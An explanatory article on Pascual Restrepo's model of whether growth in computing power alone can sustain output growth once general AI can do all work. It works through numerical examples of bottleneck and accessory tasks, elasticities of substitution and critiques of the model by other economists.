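# Can more computing power alone keep an economy growing once AI can do all kinds of work?

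## The question and the economics it rests on

Economic growth is an increase in the goods and services an economy produces. For two centuries, growth in rich countries has depended on technology that lets each worker produce more. Economists have asked whether growth could come to depend instead on the amount of computing power, or compute, available to run artificial intelligence (AI), if AI becomes able to do any kind of work.

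In *We Wont be Missed*, a draft dated 4 July 2025, Yale University economist Pascual Restrepo writes that with general AI "the economy can grow simply by expanding computational capabilities". Restrepo (2025) adds that "no other form of technological progress is needed" once it is feasible to turn compute into all kinds of work. He argues that this holds even if people go on doing some "accessory" work, which can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy expands. His tentative examples include crafts, fine dining and the work of academic economists.

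The passage makes three claims, and critics tend to attack them one at a time.

- Growth in compute is enough to keep output growing. In Restrepo's model the two eventually grow at the same rate, so compute that expands by 20% a year brings 20% growth in output.
- Nothing else has to improve. This is narrower than it sounds, because Restrepo counts the expansion of compute as a form of technological progress in its own right, and he justifies it by pointing to Moore's law, the long record of rapid improvement in chips. An economy of this kind could do without better engines, seeds or medicines, and without better AI software once general AI exists. It might still need better chips.
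- Accessory work that nobody automates does not get in the way.

Restrepo wrote the chapter for a conference that the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held at Stanford University on 18 and 19 September 2025. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the organisers, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, say they asked the authors to assume that AI of this power exists and to think through what follows. The claim is therefore conditional, and Restrepo does not forecast when or whether general AI will arrive.

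Restrepo reworded the claim in October. The revised *We Won't be Missed* (2025) states that no other technological progress "is required for sustained growth", and it calls accessory work "supplementary" work. The new wording makes it clearer that the claim is about whether growth can continue, and leaves open what might make it faster. Restrepo also disclosed in the revision that he had sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company, since May 2025.

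### What compute is

Compute, which Restrepo writes as Q, is the number of calculations that all the chips and data centres in an economy can perform per second. An economy has to divide this capacity among competing uses. By Restrepo's figures, it rose from 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007, or about 29% a year. He puts current capacity at 10²¹, based on a 2023 estimate. He also cites a speculative long-run figure of 10⁵⁴ to show how much further capacity might grow.

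For comparison, he cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. On those numbers, 10²¹ operations per second equals between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, while all eight billion human brains together would perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. A *Fortune* article, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), mistakenly gave 10¹⁸ as the computing power of all human brains combined, when it is Restrepo's upper figure for one. These comparisons count only raw arithmetic, but how much useful work a given amount of compute yields depends on the software.

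### Production, returns and substitution

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs can produce. Economists often write it Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and L is labour. Suppose a bakery with ten bakers and five ovens bakes 1,000 loaves a day. Three properties of its production function matter for the argument about compute.

*Constant returns to scale* means that doubling every input doubles output. If ten bakers with five ovens make 1,000 loaves, twenty bakers with ten ovens make 2,000. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2020) defend this assumption for a whole economy by imagining a second earth, with all its labour and capital, which would presumably double output. But a second earth would also double the supply of land and minerals, which a real economy cannot do.

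The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs unchanged. If ten bakers sharing five ovens make 1,000 loaves, and an eleventh raises the total to 1,060, the eleventh baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. A twelfth might add only 55, because the ovens are getting crowded. Economists call this diminishing returns.

The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is 0.5 and machines become 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms will use about 0.5% more machines per worker. If σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper for the same work.

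The value of σ determines what happens when one input grows and the other does not. For example, an economy might start with 100 workers and 100 machines producing 100 units of output, then add machines while the number of workers stays at 100.

| Machines | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if machines and workers are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 133 | 141 | 150 |
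| 1,000 | 182 | 316 | 550 |
| 10,000 | 198 | 1,000 | 5,050 |

The formulas behind the columns are 2KL/(K + L), √(KL) and (K + L)/2, and all three have constant returns to scale. With σ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines alone does not quite double output, and no number of machines can raise it above 200. With σ at 1, output has no ceiling, but each doubling of machines raises it by only 41%. Under perfect substitution, every extra machine adds half a unit of output, however many there are already.

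### Why growth today needs more than machines

The present economy looks most like the first column. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is now at most one, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a later and more technical version of their survey. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review of many studies with an average estimate of 0.3, and more recent work with values between 0.4 and 0.7.

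Capital can accumulate because people save part of what the economy produces each year and turn it into new machines, so the stock of machines grows along with output. Labour does not grow this way, since a richer economy does not automatically have more workers. Machines therefore become plentiful relative to people, each additional machine adds less to output, and growth from investment alone fades out.

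Labour-augmenting technology, which lets one worker do the work of more than one, has kept growth going. If each of the 100 workers can do what two did before, the economy has the equivalent of 200 workers. With 200 machines to match, output is 200, as constant returns imply, and the ceiling on output also doubles. Trammell and Korinek put the pace of this improvement in the developed world at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, fast enough to double a worker's effective contribution every 35 years. Firms also have good reason to look for such technology, because it eases the shortage of labour, the scarcer input.

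The division of income also fits an economy where effective labour and capital grow together. Capital's share has stayed at roughly a third across the developed world, as Trammell and Korinek point out. If machines had accumulated while the workforce stayed the same, that share should have fallen as it does in the first column of the table, where owners of capital would receive half of all income when there are 100 machines but only 9% when there are 1,000.

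Jones and Tonetti calculate that labour-augmenting productivity in the US private business sector grew by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023, while capital-augmenting productivity fell by 1.0% a year. They attribute much of this pattern to automation. When machines take over a task, the same workers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets more labour and labour appears more productive. Capital has to cover more tasks and appears less productive. The term "labour-augmenting" is therefore misleading in one respect, because it suggests that people got better at their jobs, when much of the measured improvement comes from machines taking over part of their work.

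If machines could replace workers in every use, the economy would move to the last column of the table. Accumulating machines alone could then sustain exponential growth, even if the machines never improved, because scarce labour would no longer limit output. Trammell and Korinek derive this result for capital in general, where saving pays for new machines. Restrepo gives compute the same role but takes its growth as given rather than deriving it from saving and investment.

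### What general AI means here

Restrepo's definition of general AI starts from α, the amount of compute needed to match one unit of human work in a task. If matching one bookkeeper takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, a data centre capable of 10¹⁸ can do the work of a thousand. Better algorithms lower α. α is infinite for tasks that nobody knows how to do by computer.

General AI, in this sense, exists once α is finite for every kind of economically valuable work. It is a state of knowledge, which Restrepo calls "the recipe of how to use compute", and a society could have the recipe long before it had enough compute to use it widely. This definition is broader than the usual ones. Trammell and Korinek, for instance, define general AI as the ability to perform all *cognitive* tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Restrepo also includes physical work, assuming that computers can control the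 necessary machines, and for that work he treats Q as a bundle of compute and energy.

He includes social work too, such as therapy and nursing. He assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch, so the difficulty makes α very high but never infinite. This is probably the most contestable part of the definition. In their conference *Discussion* of the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because human struggle is part of what spectators value in sport.

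Under this definition, a system that matched an ordinary worker in each job would count as general AI, even if it were slow and enormously expensive. It need not be superintelligence, which Restrepo describes as AI that keeps improving itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. General AI also differs from *transformative AI*, a term that refers to AI's effect on the economy rather than to what AI can do.

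The expense matters because work that AI can do may not be worth automating. Suppose the compute needed to match a hotel receptionist costs $200 an hour and the receptionist earns $25. General AI could run the desk, but the hotel has no reason to use it while the same compute earns more elsewhere. Much of today's work might stay with people for this reason, even in the long run. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already perform. It estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

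How long such a gap lasts depends on wages as well as the price of compute. Trammell and Korinek observe that if machines can do a job at *some* cost, rising wages will eventually make using them profitable. Restrepo agrees for work that is essential to growth, but he thinks wages in some accessory work may never rise that far, because there are already plenty of people to do it.

### Three views of what growth would depend on

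Restrepo's own view is that compute suffices: once general AI exists and compute keeps expanding, output can expand with it indefinitely.

A rival view is that tasks still done by people limit output, however fast everything else improves. Jones and Tonetti call these tasks "weak links". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a direct reply to Restrepo, argues that the constraint is the cost of having people verify what AI systems produce, and concludes that humans "will indeed be missed".

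Others think research matters as well as compute, since AI can help discover better technology, including better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this feedback and considers whether a shortage of human labour or compute could stop it.

The camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Restrepo accepts that growth would be faster if some compute went into science. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth does explode, but only after the last weak links have been automated.

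## The case that output grows as fast as computing capacity

Restrepo's result is easiest to see in an economy with no workers, where compute does every kind of work. Doubling compute would allow twice as much of every task, which would double output under constant returns to scale, so output and compute would grow at the same rate. An actual economy starts with billions of workers and comparatively little compute, but Restrepo sets out conditions under which its output would eventually grow as fast as compute too.

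### The model

Restrepo divides economic activity into a long list of tasks. For each task, the quantity of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human work that goes into the task, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is its compute cost. If α is 4, ten people and 20 units of compute together do 15 units of work. Within a task, people and compute are therefore perfect substitutes, at a rate that α sets. The tasks themselves may be poor substitutes for one another.

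Output depends on the work done in all the tasks: Y = F(X₁, X₂, …). F has constant returns to scale, and more work in any one task raises output, generally by less and less. People differ in their skills, and each skill suits a particular set of tasks. The compute used across all tasks cannot exceed the economy's total, which Q denotes from here on. Another assumption is that people and compute go wherever they add most to output, as they would in perfectly competitive markets.

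The result then depends on two premises. The first is that general AI arrives, so that every α becomes finite and eventually settles at a fixed value. The second is that Q grows without bound, though not necessarily at the steady exponential rate Restrepo uses as his benchmark. Both premises favour the AI industry's expectations, and Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which is a reason to examine them closely. His position doesn't affect the derivation, which anyone can check.

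A small economy with two tasks shows how the model works. Its output is Y = √(X₁·X₂), where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done on each task. Matching one unit of human work takes 1 unit of compute in task 1 and 4 units in task 2. There are 100 workers, and each can do either task. Without compute, output is highest when they split evenly between the tasks, which gives √(50 × 50) = 50.

The first units of compute go to task 1, where they replace the most human work, and workers gradually move to task 2. Once Q reaches 100, all the workers are in task 2 and compute does all of task 1. Output is then √(Q × 100), or 10√Q. Compute has to quadruple for output to double, so output grows half as fast as compute. This continues until Q reaches 400, when it becomes worthwhile to use compute in task 2 as well.

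### From workers to units of compute

Above 400, we can work out output by counting workers as compute. A worker in task 2 does what 4 units of compute would do there, so the 100 workers are equivalent to 400 units. The equivalence is exact as long as some compute is also at work in task 2, because if one more worker joined the task, 4 units of compute could move to other work. The economy therefore produces as much as it would with no workers and Q + 400 units of compute.

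If this pool doubles, the economy can double the work in both tasks, and because returns are constant, output doubles too. Output must therefore equal the pool multiplied by a constant, A, which is the output from one unit of compute split between the tasks in the best way. Here the best split is half and half, which gives 0.5 units of work in task 1 and 0.125 in task 2. A is then √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25, so when Q is above 400, output is (Q + 400)/4.

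The even split is also why the change comes at Q = 400. Task 2 should get half the pool of Q + 400, and its workers already supply the equivalent of 400 units. It therefore needs compute only when half the pool exceeds 400, which happens when Q exceeds 400.

The same steps work for any number of tasks and any F with constant returns, provided that compute is at work in all of them. The result is

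Y = A(Q + V)

where V is the compute value of labour, meaning the total compute that it would take to replace everyone's work. Each person counts at the highest α among the tasks that their skill allows, because working there frees the most compute. Restrepo points out that this form does not depend on how the economy combined people and machines beforehand. In the example, compute and labour are multiplied together while they do separate tasks, and added together afterwards.

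V stays constant while Q grows, so all growth in output comes from compute:

growth of output = growth of compute × Q/(Q + V)

The fraction is always below one, but it approaches one as Q outgrows V. When Q is 1,600, for example, the fraction is 1,600/2,000, so output grows 80% as fast as compute. If compute rises by 20%, to 1,920, output rises by 16%, from 500 to 580.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Rise in output when compute rises by 1% | Labour's share of income |
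|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50% | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 0.50% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 500 | 0.80% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 0.96% | 3.8% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 0.99% | 1.0% |

The last two columns are closely connected. Workers in the model earn what they add to output. Once Q exceeds 400, each worker frees 4 units of compute that can produce 0.25 each, so the wage is 1 however large Q becomes. That is double the 0.5 that each worker earned without compute, but total wages stay at 100 while output keeps rising. Labour's share is V/(Q + V), which tends to zero as Q grows. Output growth falls short of compute growth by exactly this proportion, so in this model output cannot grow as fast as compute while workers still receive a substantial part of income.

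Restrepo's full formula also allows for accessory work that people continue to do. This work adds a bounded amount to output, so it does not change the long-run growth rate.

### Why people and AI do not stay in separate tasks

Comparative advantage might seem to rule out this outcome. David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade when each specializes in what it does relatively well, even if one is better at everything. In his slides, Restrepo imagines AI as a country that makes bread while people make wine. If each kept to its own product, AI would never take over all the work.

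The example economy follows this pattern exactly between 100 and 400 units of compute, where AI does only task 1 and people do only task 2. But the amount of task 1 grows with compute while the amount of task 2 stays at 100, so task 2 becomes more and more valuable. If the tasks were still separate at 1,600 units of compute, output would be 400. Another unit of compute would then add 0.125 to output if used on task 1 and 0.5 if used on task 2, even though AI is much less efficient at task 2. Moving 600 of the 1,600 units to task 2 raises output to 500.

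Comparative advantage still determines what people do. All 100 workers remain in task 2, where each saves 4 units of compute instead of 1. But workers and compute don't both have to specialise. As Restrepo notes, even Ricardo's theory requires only one of the two countries to specialise. When one country is much larger, it makes both goods and sets their relative price.

His general proof applies the same reasoning to what he calls bottleneck work, which must either expand or become ever more valuable at the margin if output is to grow without limit. Output does grow without limit, because spreading compute evenly over all the tasks is enough to make it rise in proportion to Q. If a bottleneck task is left entirely to people, it cannot expand beyond what they can do, so the value of an extra unit must keep rising. The cost of using compute to produce that unit does not keep rising, because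 α is finite and compute becomes less valuable in its other uses as it grows more plentiful. Eventually the extra unit is worth more than the compute needed to produce it, so compute is used in the task.

### Two paths to the same growth rate

The long-run formula depends on the final values of α and on Q, so it doesn't show how the economy gets there. Restrepo describes two extreme cases, which differ in what limits automation.

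In the first, the algorithms exist but compute is scarce. Automation begins only when there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, starting with the tasks that need the least. The example has followed this path so far. Workers leave task 1 gradually, and output growth rises smoothly from half of compute's rate towards the full rate. The wage stays at 0.5 until compute has taken over task 1, then climbs to 1 as task 2 becomes scarcer, and stays there. In the general model, wages can dip while a task is moving from workers to compute. Restrepo suggests that a few very valuable uses, such as science, might absorb so much compute that AI spreads slowly through the rest of the economy.

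In the second case, compute is plentiful but the algorithms are missing. Suppose nobody knows how to automate task 2 until Q has reached 1,600. Just before the discovery, output is 400 and the wage is 2, because only people can do a kind of work that is very scarce. The discovery immediately raises output to 500 and cuts the wage to 1. If it came later, at a Q of 10,000, output would jump from 1,000 to 2,600. Output on this path lags behind compute for longer, then catches up suddenly. The real economy could combine the two cases, with some tasks limited by compute and others by algorithms.

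The more tasks differ in the compute they need, the longer scarce compute could delay the result. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy with cognitive and physical work, in which compute grows by about 22% a year. Cognitive work is automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. These dates mean little, because the calculation starts from 10²² operations a year, whereas Restrepo's estimate of current capacity comes to about 3 × 10²⁸. The 80-year gap is more informative, because it does not depend on the starting point. In the model, physical work needs about ten million times as much compute as cognitive work, and compute growing at 22% a year takes 80 years to increase that much.

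### Older versions of the argument

Well before this model, economists had built others in which growth comes from accumulating machines. In the simplest case, which Trammell and Korinek describe, output is a fixed multiple of capital and people save a fixed share of output. The growth rate is then the saving rate multiplied by the output from each unit of capital. If each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year and people save a quarter of all output, the economy grows by 10% a year.

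Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes output after general AI as A·F(K, L + M), where L is human labour, M is AI compute and robots, K is other capital and A is the general level of technology. M adds to human labour as Q/α does, but for the whole workforce at once. Restrepo models each task separately, so automation can require more compute in some tasks than in others, and some work can remain with people.

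The task-by-task approach also has a precedent in a model by the economist Robin Hanson (2001), *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Computers gradually take over jobs, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. Hanson adds human and computer work together within each job, much as in X = L + Q/α. In a simpler numerical version, he assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that general technology improves by 1% a year. The economy grows by 4.3% a year before machines can substitute for workers and by 45% afterwards, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If some jobs remained exclusively human and kept labour's exponent in production at 0.05 instead of zero, output would double every 27 months.

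Output in Hanson's model does not grow as fast as compute. His equations imply that the machine workforce grows by about 80% a year, measured the same way as the 45% growth in output. One reason is that, to be conservative, he assumes diminishing returns to all the inputs together. Trammell and Korinek get the same diminishing returns in a simplified version of the model by including a fixed supply of land. Output can therefore still grow very fast under weaker assumptions than Restrepo's, but it no longer keeps up with compute.

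The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner make this case in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), a paper mainly about the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that once human input no longer limits production, the accumulation of compute and robots would replace labour-augmenting technology as the main source of growth. Output growth "could then rise towards the pace of compute accumulation", which they put at 20–30% a year, in line with Moore's law. Restrepo's figures for 1980 to 2007 give 29% a year, which is within this range. At 25%, an economy doubles in size roughly every three years.

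Growiec and Prettner clarify that the relevant growth rate is that of general-purpose compute and robots. They do not expect output to keep up with the compute that companies use to train leading AI models, which has grown much faster. They also note that machines need not be perfect substitutes for people. Accumulating machines can sustain growth on its own if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people is far enough above one, although how far depends on the rest of the model.

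### What the theorem assumes

Constant returns to labour and compute alone is a demanding assumption, because the model has no separate land, minerals, buildings or ordinary machines. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss this in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, and Benzell suggests that "robots" would be a better name for what Restrepo calls compute. The name matters because, if a task needs chips, motors and electricity in fixed proportions, 20% growth in Q requires 20% growth in all three, not just in chips.

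Thompson and colleagues raise a similar concern about rare earth minerals and other inputs that human work cannot readily produce. They say Restrepo's result requires AI to be able to replace the use of materials, space and energy as well as labour. How much a fixed factor such as land slows growth depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between land and the pool of compute and labour were one, with an exponent of 0.1 on land and 0.9 on the pool. Output would then grow at no more than 90% of compute's rate. If land were harder to replace, with an elasticity below one, output would eventually stop growing.

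F also covers more than an ordinary production function. Thompson and colleagues observe that it turns work into goods and services, and then turns those into consumers' welfare. Constant returns must hold for both steps, so people who become twice as rich must still want everything in the same proportions. The model also takes the growth of compute as given.

The growth rates of output and compute become equal only in the limit, and Fradkin doubts that we can learn much from such results about the first hundred years. Restrepo's own figures support Fradkin's doubt. If raw brainpower is a fair measure of V, then V is between 100,000 and ten million times current compute. If compute grows by 29% a year, it would take 45 to 63 years to match V, and output would then be growing half as fast as compute. Better algorithms could shorten the wait considerably, because they lower V.

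The first premise, that every α becomes finite, is stronger than growth without limit requires. Thompson and colleagues propose a weaker definition of general AI, under which it needs to perform only enough tasks for output to grow indefinitely. They believe most of Restrepo's insights would survive this change, but equal growth rates might not. If nobody ever learns to automate task 2 in the example, output is still 10√Q, which has no upper limit, so AI that can do only task 1 meets the weaker definition. But output would always grow half as fast as compute, and workers would keep half of all income.

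## When work left to people slows growth and when it does not

If people permanently keep some tasks, output may still end up growing as fast as compute, or it may stop growing. The outcome depends on how valuable additional human work becomes as everything else gets more plentiful. Restrepo uses this property to sort tasks into bottleneck and accessory work, but his exact definitions differ from what the words suggest.

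### Bottleneck and accessory work

A task is *bottleneck work* if, whenever changes in the quantities of work in an economy make output grow without limit, the task's quantity or its marginal product also grows without limit. Every other task is *accessory work*, meaning that output can grow without limit in at least one way that keeps both the task's quantity and its marginal product below some fixed level.

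Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work are feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science, making decisions, moving goods, and keeping countries secure and orderly. He also counts literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges as accessory work. The July draft also included religious and civic organisations and nature conservation. He offers these only as illustrations, since the boundary between bottleneck and accessory work will depend on what future people want and what problems they face.

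He chose the bottleneck examples because it is hard to imagine an economy that keeps growing without them. The formal definition uses a slightly different test, which may give a different result for food. No economy can do without food, but a population of fixed size can eat only so much. Once everyone had enough, the rest of the economy could keep growing while the amount of food work stayed the same and an extra meal was worth little. Food work would then be accessory by the formal definition. Fradkin similarly thinks of accessory work as work that people can have enough of, and his example is live music.

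Fradkin also reports that people at the NBER conference wanted a different word for "bottleneck". They were using it for a small step in an existing process that AI cannot yet do, such as supplying a bank account number, whereas Restrepo had used it for work such as exploring space. In his sense, the word describes how much the economy needs the work, whoever does it, so a task can remain a bottleneck long after computers have learned to do it.

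### Why only accessory work can stay with people

Once general AI exists, a bottleneck task eventually becomes valuable enough to justify using compute for it, so only accessory work can stay entirely with people.

The argument leaves open whether accessory work does stay with people. That depends on its compute cost, as another small economy shows. Its output is

Y = X₁ + X₁·X₂/(X₁ + X₂)

The first term is what task 1 produces alone, and the second is what task 2 adds, which is always less than X₂. Task 1 is a bottleneck because output can never exceed twice X₁, so output can grow without limit only if X₁ does. Task 2 is accessory because one more unit of it never adds more than 1 to output.

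The economy has 100 people, who can do only task 2. Matching one unit of human work takes 1 unit of compute in task 1 and 2 units in task 2. A unit of compute therefore adds at least 1 to output in task 1 and always less than 0.5 in task 2, so all compute goes to task 1, however much there is.

| Compute (Q) | Output | Rise in output when compute rises by 1% | Pay per worker | Cost of replacing one worker with compute |
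|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 0.83% | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 900 | 990 | 0.92% | 0.81 | 2.02 |
| 9,900 | 9,999 | 0.99% | 0.98 | 2.00 |

Output approaches Q + 100, so it eventually grows as fast as compute even though compute never does any of task 2. The people add at most 100 to output, which matters less and less as Q grows. The result would be the same if task 2 took ten units of compute per unit of human work, or if no amount of compute could do it.

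Suppose instead that better algorithms have cut the compute needed per unit of task 2 to 0.5. Using some compute on task 2 then becomes worthwhile once Q passes about 273. The task is still accessory, because the definition doesn't depend on α, but people no longer do all of it. Each worker now saves half a unit of compute, and output is about 1.07 × (Q + 50). When Q is 900, output is 1,018 instead of 990.

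### What limits pay in accessory work

In both versions of the example, pay eventually stops rising, because firms would switch to compute if a worker cost more than the compute needed to replace them. Restrepo writes this upper limit on pay as A·α, where α is the amount of compute needed to replace the worker and A is what one more unit of compute adds to output. In the long run A settles at a constant, so the limit does not rise as the economy grows.

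When the compute cost of task 2 is 0.5, pay reaches its limit of 0.54 at Q = 273 and stays there. When the compute cost is 2, the limit is about 2, but pay never exceeds 1 because an extra unit of the work is never worth more than that. With the lower compute cost, the economy produces more and workers are paid less.

Restrepo attributes the low pay to too many workers already being available for such work. In this example, however, the number of workers does not affect pay in the long run, since even a single worker's pay would approach 1. The number can matter when people do several kinds of accessory work, because one kind may have too many workers relative to the others.

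The limit on pay also explains why accessory work does not hold back long-run growth. With constant returns to scale, output equals people's total pay plus the income from compute. Because the number of people is fixed and their pay is bounded, their total pay is bounded too, so almost all further growth has to come from compute. In his conference slides, Restrepo describes the result for workers as stable employment without growing wages.

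### If compute can never do one of the tasks

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can do any task. Suppose instead that nobody ever finds a way to automate one task, so people keep doing it. The effect on growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between that task and the rest.

Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks and a constant σ. Compute does task 1, and 100 people do task 2. With 100 units of compute, output is 100.

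If σ is below one, output has a ceiling, but the economy could stagnate quite soon or only after an enormous expansion. In the earlier example of machines and workers, σ was 0.5 and the ceiling was 200. Output can rise to (1/s)^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level, where s is the human task's initial share of income. If s is one half, the ceiling is twice the starting level when σ is 0.5 and 512 times when σ is 0.9. If σ is 0.5 and s is only a tenth, output can grow tenfold.

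If σ equals one, output has no ceiling, but it always grows more slowly than compute. Its growth rate equals compute's growth rate multiplied by the automated tasks' share of income. If compute grows by 20% a year and automated tasks account for 90% of income, output grows by 18% a year.

If σ is above one, output grows more slowly than compute at first, but its growth rate gradually catches up. The table compares the three cases and adds the accessory example with a compute cost of 2.

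| Economy | Output when Q = 10,000 | Output when Q = 1,000,000 | Rise in output when compute rises by 1%, at Q = 1,000,000 | Marginal product of task 2 at Q = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 198 | 200 | almost 0 | 2 |
| σ = 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.50% | 50 |
| σ = 2 | 3,025 | 255,025 | 0.99% | 25 |
| Accessory example | 10,099 | 1,000,100 | 1.00% | 1 |

The four economies differ in what compute could produce if nobody worked. With constant returns, output per unit of compute depends only on the amount of human work per unit of compute. As compute expands, that amount shrinks towards zero, and output per unit of compute approaches what one unit could produce alone. When σ is 2, this is 0.25, so output ends up at about a quarter of Q and grows at the same rate as Q. When σ is one or less, compute alone produces nothing, and output becomes an ever smaller fraction of Q.

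### What the labels hide

It would be natural to assume that bottleneck work is the work that would hold back growth if people had to keep it. The definition does not have that meaning. When σ is constant, the marginal product of task 2 in these economies is

½ × (Y/X₂)^(1/σ)

If output grows without limit while X₂ stays at 100, this expression also grows without limit for any finite σ. So every task is a bottleneck, whether σ is 1, 2 or 50. Tasks are also bottlenecks when σ is below one, because output then cannot grow without limit unless every task expands.

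The label thus covers both work that would stop growth and work that would hardly slow it. When σ is 2, the marginal product of the human task rises from 0.5 to 25 as compute expands from 100 to 1,000,000, but the task's share of income falls from 50% to 1%. According to the July draft, neglected bottleneck work would capture "an expanding share of output". Restrepo was right to remove this phrase in October, because it is true only when σ is below one.

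In the podcast, Benzell calls work a bottleneck when σ is at or below one and accessory when σ is above one. This distinction does not match the definition when σ is constant, but it is the better guide to whether human work would slow growth in the long run.

For work to be accessory, its marginal product must stay bounded as compute expands, and a σ above one does not guarantee this. Trammell and Korinek find the same dividing line for wages in an economy with a constant σ. Wages do not rise as machines accumulate if machines are perfect substitutes for labour, but they rise with output if σ is above one and finite, because machines still complement labour a little. Accessory work must therefore approach being a perfect substitute for everything else as compute expands. In the accessory example, σ is only 0.83 when Q is 100, then rises to 4.6 when Q is 900 and to about 50 when Q is 9,900.

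This is a strong condition on what people want. If hand-served restaurant meals are accessory, there must be a price above which nobody would buy one more, even in a society a thousand times as rich. With σ constant at 2, that society would pay about 32 times as much for an extra meal if the number of meals stayed the same. Evidence on how people's spending changes as they grow richer therefore helps show whether Restrepo's examples of accessory work are good ones.

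We cannot tell from estimates of σ in today's economy whether work left to people will slow growth, because σ may change as compute expands. In the accessory example, human work looks hard to replace at first, with σ below one, but turns out not to slow growth.

The opposite can also happen. Imagine that people enjoy films and restaurant meals equally. A film takes 9 units of compute and 1 unit of human work, and a meal takes 1 unit of compute and 9 units of human work. With 100 units of each input, the economy makes 10 films and 10 meals. As compute expands to 900, workers move from meals to films, and total output rises in a straight line from 20 to 100. Over this range, compute and people appear to be perfect substitutes. Beyond 900, everyone is already making films, so more compute adds nothing.

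But Restrepo's growth result holds even if no work is accessory, as long as a finite amount of compute *can* do each task. Suppose that, in the economies with constant σ, each unit of task 2 takes 4 units of compute. Using compute for that task becomes worthwhile when Q reaches 200 if σ is 0.5, 400 if σ is 1, and 1,600 if σ is 2. The harder it is to replace the human work with other work, the sooner automating it becomes worthwhile.

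Under constant returns, human work can keep output from eventually growing in step with compute only if no amount of compute can do that work and the rest of the economy cannot produce anything of value without it. Performances that people watch because a person is performing are a good candidate for the first condition. Restrepo doubts that they meet the second, because AI-generated entertainment would compete with them.

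### How many tasks AI has to be able to do

These conditions help to judge Thompson and colleagues' weaker definition of general AI, which requires AI to do only enough tasks for output to grow without limit.

They support the proposal with an economy in which every task is accessory. Its output Y is defined by

K(X₁/Y) + K(X₂/Y) + … = 1

This is known as a Kimball aggregator. The function K rises from K(0) = 0 to K(1) = 1, less and less steeply. The crucial assumption is that its slope at zero is finite, so the first small amount of a missing task has finite value. Expanding any single task is enough to make output grow without limit, while the quantities and marginal products of all the other tasks stay bounded.

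One function with these properties is K(x) = 2x/(1 + x). If an amount of compute Q does one task and 100 people do the other, output is 300 when Q is 100 and approaches Q + 400 as Q grows. An extra unit of human work never adds more than 4 units of output. AI would need to master only one of the two tasks for output to eventually grow as fast as compute.

The tasks in this example are accessory only because K has a finite slope at zero. An economy with a constant σ above one fits the same equation, with K(x) = x^(1 − 1/σ), but its slope at zero is infinite. The marginal product of a neglected task then grows without limit, so the task is a bottleneck. The example therefore shows that an economy made up entirely of accessory tasks is possible, but gives no reason to think that the real economy resembles it.

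The earlier two-task example showed that an economy can meet the proposed definition and yet always grow more slowly than compute. Restrepo's growth rate would hold under a somewhat stronger definition, which requires that the tasks AI can do be enough to produce something of value on their own. With constant returns, doubling those tasks would at least double what they produce alone, so output would eventually grow in proportion to compute. Under this definition, AI would not need to replace athletes, provided an economy without human sport could still produce other things people value.

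### Physical work

Physical work is often the leading candidate for work that AI cannot take over. Marc Bara applies the model to it in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. Moravec's paradox is that perception, movement and handling objects come easily to people but take far more computing than mathematics and logic, which people find hard. Bara concludes that workers doing essential physical tasks could keep a positive share of income even if compute grows without limit.

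Restrepo's compute requirement, α, differs from task to task, so Bara is mistaken in attributing this result to dropping an assumption by Restrepo that all tasks need the same amount of compute. A high α for physical work delays automation, by about 80 years in Bara's numerical example, but does not change the economy's long-run outcome.

Bara's results come from two other changes, making α infinite for some essential physical tasks and putting an upper limit on compute. Each removes one of Restrepo's premises. Bara acknowledges that with a finite α and unlimited growth in compute, physical work is eventually automated too.

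The evidence that Bara cites suggests that some work would take a large but finite amount of computing. He gives estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for real-time physical work such as handling objects, which is close to the range that Restrepo cites for a human brain. Showing that α is infinite would require evidence that no amount of computing and machinery could do the work.

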